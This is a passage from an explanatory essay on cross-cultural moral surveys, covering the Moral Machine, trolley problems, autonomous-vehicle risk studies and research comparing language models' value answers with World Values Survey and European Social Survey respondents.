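| Wording of the impartial option | Respondents | Chose it for gender (%) | Chose it for age (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives of both groups equally | 1,223 in the US and UK | 97.9 | 77.3 |
| Decide without considering personal features | 843 in the US | 92.6 | 61.1 |
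| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 102 recruited online | 89.5 | 41.2 |

Most respondents favour ignoring gender under all three wordings, including the alternation version, which spells out the killing in every answer and so addresses much of the Moral Machine team's objection. The majority for ignoring age shrinks as the option becomes more concrete, and it disappears in the last study, where 59 per cent saved the child. That study was tiny, and the samples differ, so the wording may not account for the whole fall. Still, a government can probably count on public support for banning distinctions by sex if it explains the alternative, but it should expect disagreement over banning distinctions by age.

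### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode, which presented three versions of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to kill one person to save five. In each version, a runaway railway wagon is heading for five people, and the visitor decides what a man in blue should do. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the responses of 70,000 people who answered all three.

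- In Switch, he can divert the wagon onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
- In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five. The wagon will kill the one person on it, and hitting that person brings it to a halt.
- In Footbridge, he can push a large person off a bridge into the wagon's path, which will kill that person and slow the wagon enough to spare the five.

Averaged across countries, 81 per cent of participants would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The usual explanation is that Footbridge differs from Switch in two ways. The death is the means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and the man making the choice has to use force on somebody with his own hands. Loop needs no such force, but people find it hard to decide whether the man intends the death or only foresees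 it, which may be why support for the sacrifice falls in between.

An earlier project, Many Labs 2, put the three problems to people in 19 countries, and in two of those countries the order of Switch and Loop was reversed. Those two samples had about 39 answers per problem, so the exceptions were probably noise. The larger study's participants were also unrepresentative. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a questionnaire, three-quarters were men, three-quarters were under 32, and most were secular and left of centre. This skew casts more doubt on the percentages than on the order. An earlier survey with random samples of 1,000 people each in the United States, China and Russia also found that people accept the sacrifice more readily in Switch than in Loop. But other research has found that people born after 1990 are more willing than earlier generations to accept sacrifices like the one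 in Footbridge, so a sample of pensioners would probably have produced a Footbridge figure well below 51 per cent.

Countries that ranked the three sacrifices in the same order differed considerably in how many people accepted each one. On average, 51 per cent accepted the push from the footbridge, but support varied widely, and only some countries had a majority in favour. A legislator who wanted to know whether the man in blue should go to prison would learn little from the universal order, because a country could share it and still excuse him in all three cases or convict him in all three.

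Participants in the United States were much more willing to sacrifice one person than participants in China or Japan, which fits the long-held idea of a divide between East and West. But the United States was among the most willing of the Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least willing of the Eastern ones. Researchers who compare only these countries, as many have, will therefore tend to exaggerate the divide. Asian countries also differed a great deal from one another.

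Awad and colleagues looked for an explanation in relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Where it is low, people keep the same friends and associates for life and have more to lose by alienating them. Other experiments had found that people who endorse sacrifice in trolley problems seem less trustworthy to others. The researchers therefore expected support for sacrifice to be rarer in societies with low relational mobility, and it was. Across the 23 countries with data, the correlation between relational mobility and willingness to sacrifice was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The correlations remained when the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity.

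Asian countries drove most of the effect, and the correlations among them alone were even higher, at 0.95, 0.83 and 0.93. However, the calculation included only six Asian countries, and the experiments on trustworthiness took place in Western societies where relational mobility is high. If the explanation is right, any national percentage is harder to interpret, because social pressure could either keep people from admitting that they would sacrifice the one person or make the idea unthinkable to them. In the first case, people in two countries with different percentages might privately agree.

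### Sharing out everyday risk

All of these dilemmas assume that somebody is certain to die and that the car or the man in blue can choose who. Krügel's (2024) dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, recounts the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's objection that these assumptions are rarely both true on a road, since a car with enough control to choose its victim could usually avoid the crash. Himmelreich also thinks that trolley problems concern personal morality, on which people are unlikely to agree, when the real issue is the political one of which driving rules a whole society could accept.

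Ordinary driving raises that question constantly, because any change in a car's position moves risk from one person to another. A Google patent from 2014 describes a self-driving car that keeps further from a lorry on one side even if this takes it closer to a small car on the other. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in an article also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, gave 1,807 people in Germany a task based on such situations. Respondents saw a self-driving car between two other road users and dragged it to whichever of 99 positions they thought it should drive in. They learned that a collision was very unlikely, that the car could hit only one of its neighbours, that moving closer to one made hitting it more likely, and that everyone involved in a collision would die.

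The chance of any collision was lowest in the middle and rose ever more steeply towards either side. A respondent who wanted as few collisions as possible would therefore leave the car in the middle, whoever was in the other vehicles. A respondent who also cared how many people a collision would kill would move it towards the vehicle with fewer people. For an empty self-driving car, the number of deaths to expect is

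expected deaths = (chance of hitting left × people on left) + (chance of hitting right × people on right)

Suppose that five people are on the left and one is on the right, and that in the middle position the car hits each side once in a million journeys. That makes two collisions and six deaths per million journeys. If the car moves to the right, so that the chance of hitting the left side halves and the chance of hitting the right side doubles, there will be 2.5 collisions but only 4.5 deaths. The move saves lives overall at the expense of the person on the right. (The task gave respondents no such figures; they had only the picture and a red bar under each vehicle that grew with the risk.)

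German respondents put the car almost exactly in the middle when there was one person on each side, and moved it away from the fuller vehicle when the numbers were unequal. The shift was modest, at about ten of a possible 49 positions when there were five people against one and nobody in the self-driving car. Respondents who had to imagine themselves inside the car chose much the same positions, although this exposed them to more risk than the middle would have. Earlier research on unavoidable crashes had found a "social dilemma", in which people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives but would rather ride in one that protects them. Krügel and Uhl invited some respondents back to check that they had understood the risk, and 92 per cent correctly said that a collision was least likely in the middle. The risk was only imagined, though, and the researchers suggest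 repeating the task with real money that participants lose if their car crashes.

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) then compared preferences about traffic risk among almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. In every country, the vast majority took into account the severity of an accident as well as its likelihood, and the balance between the two hardly differed between countries. The social dilemma disappeared in all eight. People in all eight countries also gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability called for. Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus is easier to reach on sharing out risk than on whom to save in a crash.

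That comparison is slightly unfair to the crash studies. Eight countries offer fewer chances to find an outlier than the Moral Machine's 130. More importantly, the task in Germany varied how many people were at risk, what they were travelling in and whether the respondent was among them, but not their age, sex or social status, on which the Moral Machine's countries had differed. If respondents had seen a pensioner on one side of the yellow car and a child on the other, the same disagreements might have appeared. To show that presenting risks instead of certain deaths increases agreement, researchers would have to present the same victims both ways, once facing certain death and once facing a small chance of it. Answers on a scale can also reflect habits of response. In a country where people tend to choose the middle of any scale, respondents would seem to care only about avoiding collisions.

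In an earlier article, Krügel and Uhl go further and consider training cars on the judgements of a representative sample. They connect this with contract theories of ethics, which hold that imposing a risk is justified only if the people affected have agreed to it, and suggest that such a car could embody an "aggregate consensus". But averaging people's positions does not show that they agree to the result. Someone who left the car in the middle, because they think nobody should bear extra risk for travelling alone, has not consented to the spot ten places to the right. They might accept it as the outcome of a fair vote, but the task did not measure whether they would.

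### Direction, order and strength

Researchers can report which side people favour, how they rank several cases, or how strongly they hold a view. The same set of answers may show agreement on the first two and disagreement on the third. The trolley data and the Moral Machine's clusters of countries would each support an article about a universal moral sense as easily as one about cultural divides. A reader who hears of a global consensus or a clash of cultures needs to know which of these the researchers measured.

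The choice of options can matter even more, because a new option may replace the majority answer, as it did when people could choose to have a car ignore gender.

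## Language models compared with World Values Survey respondents

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly compared language models' survey answers with people's, usually on questions from the World Values Survey. Most have found that models' answers about values are closer to those of Western publics than to those of others. Models have changed a great deal in that time, and several leading ones now come from China, so the early results may not describe the models people use today.

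### From a question to a distance

A country's answer to a survey question is a distribution, such as 70 per cent for one option and 30 per cent for the other. A language model gives one reply at a time, so researchers need a way to get a distribution from it. The model writes each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers who can see these probabilities can read off how likely the model is to choose each option. If the company keeps them private, researchers ask the same question many times, often 20, and count the replies.

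Suppose the model is asked whether it is more important for children to learn independence or obedience, and it picks independence 18 times out of 20. The table compares the model's answers with those of two invented countries.

| | Independence (%) | Obedience (%) | Distance from the model | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90 | 10 | | |
| Country A | 70 | 30 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
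| Country B | 40 | 60 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The table uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. The idea behind it is that if two groups answer differently, pooling them produces more variety than the groups had, on average, by themselves. The formula is

distance = √(H(pooled) − ½ H(model) − ½ H(country))

where H is entropy, a measure of variety. On a two-option question, entropy is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. Pooling the model and Country A in equal parts gives 80 per cent for independence and 20 per cent for obedience, which has an entropy of 0.722. The model's own entropy is 0.469 and Country A's is 0.881, so the distance is √(0.722 − 0.675), or about 0.22. Subtracting this from 1 gives the similarity. Researchers repeat the calculation for every question, average the similarities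 for each country and rank the countries.

The ranking shows which country's answers are closest to the model's, but not how similar they are. Country A ranks first even though the model does not answer much like its people, three in ten of whom chose obedience. It would still have ranked first if the model had picked independence all 20 times.

Other researchers place the model on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They ask it the map's ten questions, convert its answers into two coordinates with the same weights they use for countries, and measure the straight-line distance to each country. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) explains that the weights come from principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis, and that a final rescaling matches the scores to the published map. The result is easy to plot, but a model that always gives moderate answers could land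 on the same spot as a country whose people are deeply divided.

### The first comparisons

In an early and influential study from Anthropic, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) assembled a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions called GlobalOpinionQA. It draws 353 questions from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's international surveys, which cover topics such as politics, religion and technology. The researchers took the probabilities that one of Anthropic's own models assigned to the answer options and used Jensen-Shannon distance to compare them with the distribution of human responses in each country. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

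This was not very surprising, since most of the model's training text was in English and most of the people who rated its replies were North American. Anthropic had also trained it on written principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but these were evidently not enough. The amount of training on human ratings had little effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled.

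One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians chose it in the surveys. On questions like this, the model's answers did not reflect the disagreement within each country, even the United States, which it most resembled.

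In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) argued that people who call a language model "human-like" should say which humans they mean. They compared ChatGPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of 94,278 people from 65 nations, treating the model as one more country. *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026), an article based on an interview with Atari, reports that ChatGPT's answers were closest to those of Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Psychologists call such societies WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Atari and colleagues also found that a model's performance on psychological tasks most resembled that of people from WEIRD societies, and that the resemblance decreased with distance from those societies, with a correlation of −0.70.

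*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023, later extended to models from 2024) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024), on the Inglehart-Welzel map with 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra, about 1.6 from Uruguay, 3.95 from Ghana, 4.00 from Libya and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression values. They differed more on the axis from traditional to secular values, but with no trend over time. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average on that axis, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were more secular.

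Tao and colleagues began their prompts with "You are an average human being", or a variant such as "typical person" or "world citizen". They were asking the model to answer as a typical person rather than to give its own view. Finland has fewer than six million people and lies far towards the upper right of the map, so a model that gives Finnish answers for the average human being describes the world's population inaccurately. A model with secular opinions of its own could in principle still have answered correctly.

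### Sharing a country's views and knowing them

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, a study from Utrecht University by Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), concerns the second of these abilities, knowing what people elsewhere think. Every prompt named a country. For most models, the researchers compared the probabilities of opposite endings to sentences such as "In Jordan, divorce is always justifiable" and "In Jordan, divorce is never justifiable". OpenAI did not give them access to the probabilities for its chat models, so they asked those models for a numerical rating instead. They then correlated the results with national averages for 19 behaviours in the World Values Survey and eight in a 2013 Pew survey.

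The correlations for GPT-4o were 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with Pew. Those for Llama 2 70B, an older model from Meta, were −0.33 and −0.60, so it tended to rate behaviours as acceptable where people rejected them. Larger models did not always do better. Errors were largest on political violence, suicide and theft.

A correlation of 0.50 may reflect moral rankings that most countries share rather than a grasp of cultural differences. The calculation covers many behaviours at once, and people nearly everywhere consider theft worse than divorce. A model that reproduced only this shared ranking, and nothing about how Jordan differs from Sweden, would still score well. Mohammadi and colleagues also coded missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. If they included those zeros in the averages, countries where many people declined to answer would look more disapproving than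 they are. The paper dates from 2025, but the newest models it tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, came out in 2024.

### Newer models and models made in China

In June 2026, *The Economist* put World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post, quotes the article at length. On a map of countries' values, most models fell in the same quarter as the Western democracies but further out, with more secular answers and a stronger emphasis on self-expression than the countries there. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception. It scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly every country. Calling these models "Western" is therefore slightly misleading, because many people in the West would find their answers unfamiliar.

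*The Economist* also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Its answers rated God as extremely important and described it as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". These results suggest that training text strongly influences a model's answers, and that the skew is towards the West of recent decades, since older Western text produced a model with much more traditional values.

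If training text and developers' choices cause the skew, Chinese models might answer more like Chinese people, especially as the Chinese government requires them to embody socialist values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten Chinese and ten American models. They used 19 World Values Survey items, which ask how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and tax evasion are, and the 36 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They put each item to each model 20 times and compared the average replies with the answers of several thousand people in the two countries.

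Haslett and colleagues first adjusted for each respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings. They then calculated how closely each model's pattern of ratings matched each person's, on a scale from −1 (opposite patterns) to 1 (the same pattern). Both Chinese and American models were closer to American respondents than to Chinese ones on both questionnaires. On the World Values Survey items, the average similarity was about 0.30 higher for American respondents than for Chinese ones, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for models made in China.

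Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, never answered some World Values Survey items, such as whether abortion is justifiable, so the main comparison on that survey left them out. When the researchers told the models to answer as a Chinese or American national, all but three answered every item, and the missing answers were on the same items as before.

A few topics contributed most to the gap between the models and Chinese respondents. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits as less justifiable. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the main difference was on care. Americans and models rated the items about protecting others from harm highest, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Haslett and colleagues suggest that developers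 everywhere now train models to be "harmless", a goal closer to American answers than to Chinese ones. They also mention the large share of English text on the internet and OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models on output from OpenAI's models. Companies disclose too little about their training to show how much each factor matters.

In the same data, the average Chinese answers to the moral foundations questionnaire were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The models' closer match to Americans may therefore arise partly because Americans' answers are easier for anyone to resemble. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers found that every model tilted towards Americans much more than the Chinese average did.

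A four-page workshop paper by Kan, He and colleagues (2026), *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, seems to contradict this. They found that Western models consistently put individualistic values such as "Autonomy" first, while Chinese models favoured "Harmony". They attribute the difference to the models' training text and later human feedback.

The two results can both be true, because American and Chinese models can differ in the way Kan and colleagues describe while all of them are closer to American respondents than to Chinese ones. For example, if typical Chinese respondents were at 0 on a scale and typical Americans at 10, American models could be at 9 and Chinese models at 7. The larger study found a small difference of this kind on the World Values Survey. It also provides the stronger evidence about which people the models resemble, since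 it compares 20 models with thousands of people.

### Differences within countries

The comparisons so far have treated each country as a single respondent. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared models with individuals instead. They used the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They chose it partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and published results in their training text, and may be repeating them.

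The Ghent study covered ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. (Two of the ten were the same Mistral model with different reasoning settings.) The researchers selected 47 questions on subjects such as trust, climate change, European unification, gay rights and personal values. They asked each one 20 times, in English, and took the model's most common reply. They then left out eight questions that at least one model would not answer, most of them on controversial topics or particular institutions. For each remaining question, they gave every person a score:

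score = 1 − (gap between the person's answer and the model's) ÷ (number of possible answers)

On a scale from 0 to 10, which has 11 possible answers, a person who answers 3 when the model answers 8 scores 1 − 5/11, or about 0.55. Averaging over the questions gives one score per person for each model.

The models' overall averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. A high average does not necessarily indicate agreement, because a model that answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 is never more than five points from any respondent. The two models with the highest averages, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, both tended to choose the middle of the scale. Differences between groups are more informative, and Wightman and colleagues found that the extremeness of people's answers did not account for the main patterns. The table gives some of these differences, averaged across the ten models, with the higher-scoring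 group first. The last column converts them into points on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Groups compared | Difference in score | Points on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 | 1.0 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.6 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 | 0.4 |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.1 |

Models' answers were closest to those of people in Scandinavia and central Europe, and furthest from those of people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. Within Europe, they were also closer to the answers of people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and of people who were less religious or more interested in politics. But they were closer to the answers of people on farms and in the countryside than to those of people in big cities, and closer than average to the answers of both people who spend hardly any time online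 and those who spend the most.

Wightman and colleagues tested whether Swedes scored higher than Bulgarians simply because more Swedes are well educated or well off. They reweighted each country's respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell only from 0.032 to 0.029. Bulgarians and Swedes therefore tend to differ in how closely the models match them, even when their circumstances are similar.

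National averages nevertheless hide most of the variation between individuals. A person's country explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, so at least 72 per cent was among people in the same country. Adding 15 characteristics, such as education, occupation and religion, raised the explained share to between 28 and 43 per cent. Some of the remainder is noise from careless answers, but much of it probably reflects real disagreement between people in the same country with similar backgrounds. Because people within a country differ this much, moving a model closer to the average Bulgarian would also move it further from many Bulgarians.

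The choice of questions also affects how much country seems to matter. For 21 of the questions, interviewers describe an imaginary person who holds a certain value and ask respondents how similar they are to that person. For most models, country explained much less of the variation on these questions alone than on the full set, which included political topics such as same-sex adoption and the European Union. The researchers suggest that the political questions may partly capture a country's current political climate and media. They also suspect that questions about gay rights and gender equality explain some of the gaps by religion and sex, because most models either refuse those questions or answer in favour of equal rights.

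### Asking in another language

Russians will probably write to a chatbot in Russian, and its answers might then be closer to Russian opinion than its answers in English. Durmus and colleagues tested this in 2023 by translating their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. Even in Russian, the model's answers remained closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. When asked in Turkish whether the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests, the model defended free speech, whereas 57 per cent of Turkish respondents had said that the government should have this power.

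Later studies agree. MacAndrew reports that Atari's team got nearly the same results when it repeated its comparison in Spanish and with newer models. In Haslett and colleagues' study, matching the questionnaire's language to the respondents' nationality raised the similarity on World Values Survey items by about 0.04, which is small compared with the gap of 0.30 between the two nationalities. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found that a model's moral judgments varied with the language, but that the variation did not preserve the differences between countries in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

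The language of a question can also shift a model's answers towards the views of a government instead of its people. *The Economist*, as quoted by Why Evolution Is True, describes research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put politically charged questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more its language shifted the answers in favour of the regime. The researchers attribute this to state-controlled media in the text from which models learn the language. If so, answers that sound more local in such a language may reflect state censorship.

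Kazuhiro Takemoto (2024), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and compared their answers with those of the Moral Machine website's visitors. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising. Similarly, on the earlier question about democracy and the economy, a model turned a majority view into a nearly unanimous one.

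Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, presented 6,500 scenarios to five models in ten languages. The models' choices varied by language and often differed from human choices. Llama 3 differed especially strongly, and preferred saving fewer people to saving more. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, extended the test to 19 models and more than 100 languages. The models matched human preferences considerably better in some languages than in others. Prompting a model in a particular language therefore changes its choices but does not reliably bring them closer to the preferences of that language's speakers.

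Prompting a model in a user's language probably cannot make its answers reflect the speakers' preferences for every language. Spain and Spanish-speaking Latin America are in different Moral Machine clusters, so Spanish speakers do not share a single set of preferences for a model to match. A prompt in Spanish does not show which country the user lives in, let alone what they think. Naming the country in the prompt avoids this difficulty and often changes the answers more than switching languages does, though it does not always improve them.

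### Survey answers and conversations

The Western skew appears in models' answers to questionnaires, but few people use chatbots that way. Tao and colleagues point out that people's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with what they do, but that nobody can assume the same of a model. Two models at the same point on the map might both rate divorce as justifiable, yet one might help a devout Catholic write a thoughtful letter about saving her marriage while the other nudges her towards a lawyer.

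The questionnaire format can also produce opinions that users would seldom see. Haslett and colleagues told the models to respond only with a number. When *The Economist* asked whether schools should teach children that gender identity can differ from biological sex, Claude gave the arguments on each side and declined to choose. If a researcher made Claude choose a number, the method would shape the result as much as it shaped the near-unanimous choice to save women in Bigman and Gray's forced-choice experiment.

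Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, found differences between languages in real conversations that these comparisons would have missed. Researchers used Claude to identify the values expressed in 309,815 of its own conversations on subjective matters, drawn equally from three Claude models and 20 languages. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude's replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour and praise for people's ideas, and most towards rigour in English and Russian, with more corrections and requests for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

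For the person with the business plan, this may matter more than Claude's position on a map of attitudes to God and authority. The evidence is also limited, because Claude did the labelling and the researchers' four dimensions capture only 15 per cent of the variation in its expressed values. Anthropic does not yet know what causes the differences between languages or whether users want them. Hindi speakers, for example, may prefer a warmer tone, or they may be getting worse advice.

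A model's distance from a country also does not show that the model ought to change. Haslett and colleagues' results imply that a developer who wanted to match Chinese respondents more closely would have to make its model more accepting of corporal punishment and less accepting of homosexuality. A more precise measure of distance would not help to decide whether those changes would be improvements, which is a moral question.

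## Whether the Western skew is stable and whether local opinion is the right target

A developer who wants to correct the Western skew first needs to know whether it comes from the model or the questionnaire. Researchers have tested this by changing details of the questions that should not matter, and some of the models' apparent opinions changed as well. Others have tried to shift the answers deliberately, by switching language or naming a nationality, with limited success. A separate question is whether a developer should want a model to agree with local opinion at all.

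### How the format changes the answers

Suppose a model is asked which quality matters more in raising children, and it picks independence over obedience 18 times out of 20 when independence is listed first. If it picks obedience 18 times out of 20 when the order is swapped, it tends to choose the first option, and its answers reveal nothing about how it would raise children. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) cites evidence that models sometimes favour the first option and that adding irrelevant text before a question can change their answers. It also describes a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues, in which answers varied when the researchers paraphrased questions or forced the model to reply on a fixed scale.

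Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. This is a particular worry for Moral Machine dilemmas, where the choice between two options is the entire result. If a study used the same pair of labels throughout, its results may partly reflect those labels.

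Reading a model's probabilities directly, as Anthropic did in 2023, does not avoid the problem. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites research showing that, for some models, the most probable option differs from the written answer more than half the time.

Models also switch between answering as a person and answering as a machine. Asked how important leisure is in its life, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining in the second case that an AI needs no leisure. Averaging the two would produce a moderate view that GPT-4 gave in neither case. When the researchers did not tell GPT-4 to answer as a human, only 55 per cent of its replies were usable. Across all the models, the questions with the fewest usable replies were about pride in one's country and whether abortion is justifiable. Both are among the ten questions used to construct the Inglehart-Welzel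 map, so a model's position there depends partly on questions that produce unusually few usable replies.

Even a model without opinions can produce a ranking of countries. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of people in the invented Country A and 40 per cent in the invented Country B prefer independence. A model that answered by tossing a coin would be closer to Country B, at a distance of 0.09, than to Country A, at 0.17. A careless researcher could conclude that the model shares Country B's values. Comparing models with a random answerer guards against this mistake.

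Models' answers do show some consistency. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) varied the order of the questions, the language and the size of the model, and found that each model's values were fairly consistent within one language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* gave each model each prompt 12 times, changing only the general instructions and the setting that controls randomness. On average, 87 per cent of the replies matched the most common one, ranging from 76 per cent for Llama to 94 per cent for Gemini.

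Repeating an identical question is an easy test of stability, though. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) varied the prompts and measured how well a model's positions on a set of topics correlated between runs. Repeated samples from the human survey data had correlations between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the country. The models' correlations were lower, especially outside English.

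A model's answer to a single question is therefore weak evidence of what it will say next time. The overall lean is better supported, because *LLMs and Cultural Values* found much the same pattern in ten models from American, European and Chinese companies. The models were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. Their answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Japan's presence suggests that "Western" is only an approximate name for the skew. Japan may also be on the list partly because the models' neutral answers resemble those of any public that tends to choose the middle of the scale.

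### Asking in another language or as another nationality

The same study is the largest of these attempts to move the answers. It used 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, in 11 languages, each paired with one country. For Turkey, for example, the researchers asked every question in four ways:

- in Turkish, with no role
- in Turkish, asking for the perspective of a human
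- in Turkish, asking for the perspective of a Turkish person
- in English, asking for the perspective of a Turkish person

With ten models and 12 repetitions, this produced 332,640 answers. Naming the nationality brought the answers closer to those of the country's people than switching languages did. Doing both was no better than naming the nationality in English. Neither method removed the models' bias towards the four favoured countries.

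One possible reason is that models learn about other cultures largely from English text, which often describes them from outside. Some replies relied on stereotypes. When the researchers asked Gemini to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, it proposed leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade". Tao and colleagues also found that naming a country reproduced meaningful cultural differences but made the match worse for some countries.

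Translation complicates comparisons between languages. The World Values Survey item on "having casual sex" in English refers to sex outside a formal relationship in Arabic and to frequently changing partners in German. A model's answers in German may therefore differ from its answers in English because the question is different.

Rystrøm and colleagues told each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write down their responses, rather than asking for the model's own opinion. They then counted how many responses were in favour. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and did not name a country, since real users seldom mention their nationality. They ranked the topics by support and compared this ranking with the one from people in the countries where each language is spoken.

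Of the six models tested, three were from OpenAI and three from Google's Gemma family. In Dutch, five of the six were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion, and in Danish, three were closer to American opinion than to Danish. In Portuguese, none was closer to American opinion than to opinion in Portugal and Brazil. In English, all six were closer to the opinion of Americans than to that of English speakers in general.

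Models with better language skills did not reliably match local opinion better. Gemma models that scored higher on language tests matched it better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, those with higher scores matched it better in English but worse in Dutch, with no clear difference in Danish or Portuguese. A model's consistency predicted its match with local opinion better than its language skills did, so some of what looks like cultural bias is probably noise.

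The best scores were only about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match, while most pairs of countries in the study have correlations between 0.7 and 0.95 with each other. The two kinds of correlation are not identical, but the gap suggests that a survey of a neighbouring country would predict Danish opinion better than asking one of these models in Danish.

Vicario and colleagues covered far more countries with one small model, GPT-4o-mini. They asked it how justifiable 13 actions are, ten times each, in the languages that survey interviewers had used in each country. Where interviewers had used several languages, the researchers weighted the answers by each language's share of the questionnaires. The model's answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also understated the differences between Western and non-Western countries, but the size and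 direction of the errors varied by topic.

| Subject | Examples | The model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Civic honesty | Tax evasion, bribery, fare-dodging | Stricter than people in most countries, with little variation |
| Personal and medical ethics | Divorce, abortion, homosexuality | Close to the range of Western publics in every language |
| Public order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than many non-Western publics |
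| Political violence | | More accepting than most publics, and more varied between countries |

Only the second row shows a Western skew in the usual sense. On tax evasion and bribery, the model was stricter than Western publics too, perhaps because developers train chatbots not to condone crime. That would not explain its tolerance of political violence, however.

The method also makes some of the compression unavoidable. Interviewers used only Arabic in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Morocco, and the prompts did not name a country, so nothing in them distinguished a Moroccan from an Iraqi. This fairly tests what a user gets by writing in Arabic, but it does not show what information the model has about Morocco.

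### Models in place of survey respondents

Surveys in dozens of countries are slow and expensive, so some researchers have suggested using models in place of respondents. This requires a model to accurately predict people's answers, regardless of how it would answer for itself.

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues tested whether models have that knowledge. They asked several versions of GPT to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on the same six moral foundations as in Haslett and colleagues' study. They compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people, reweighted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

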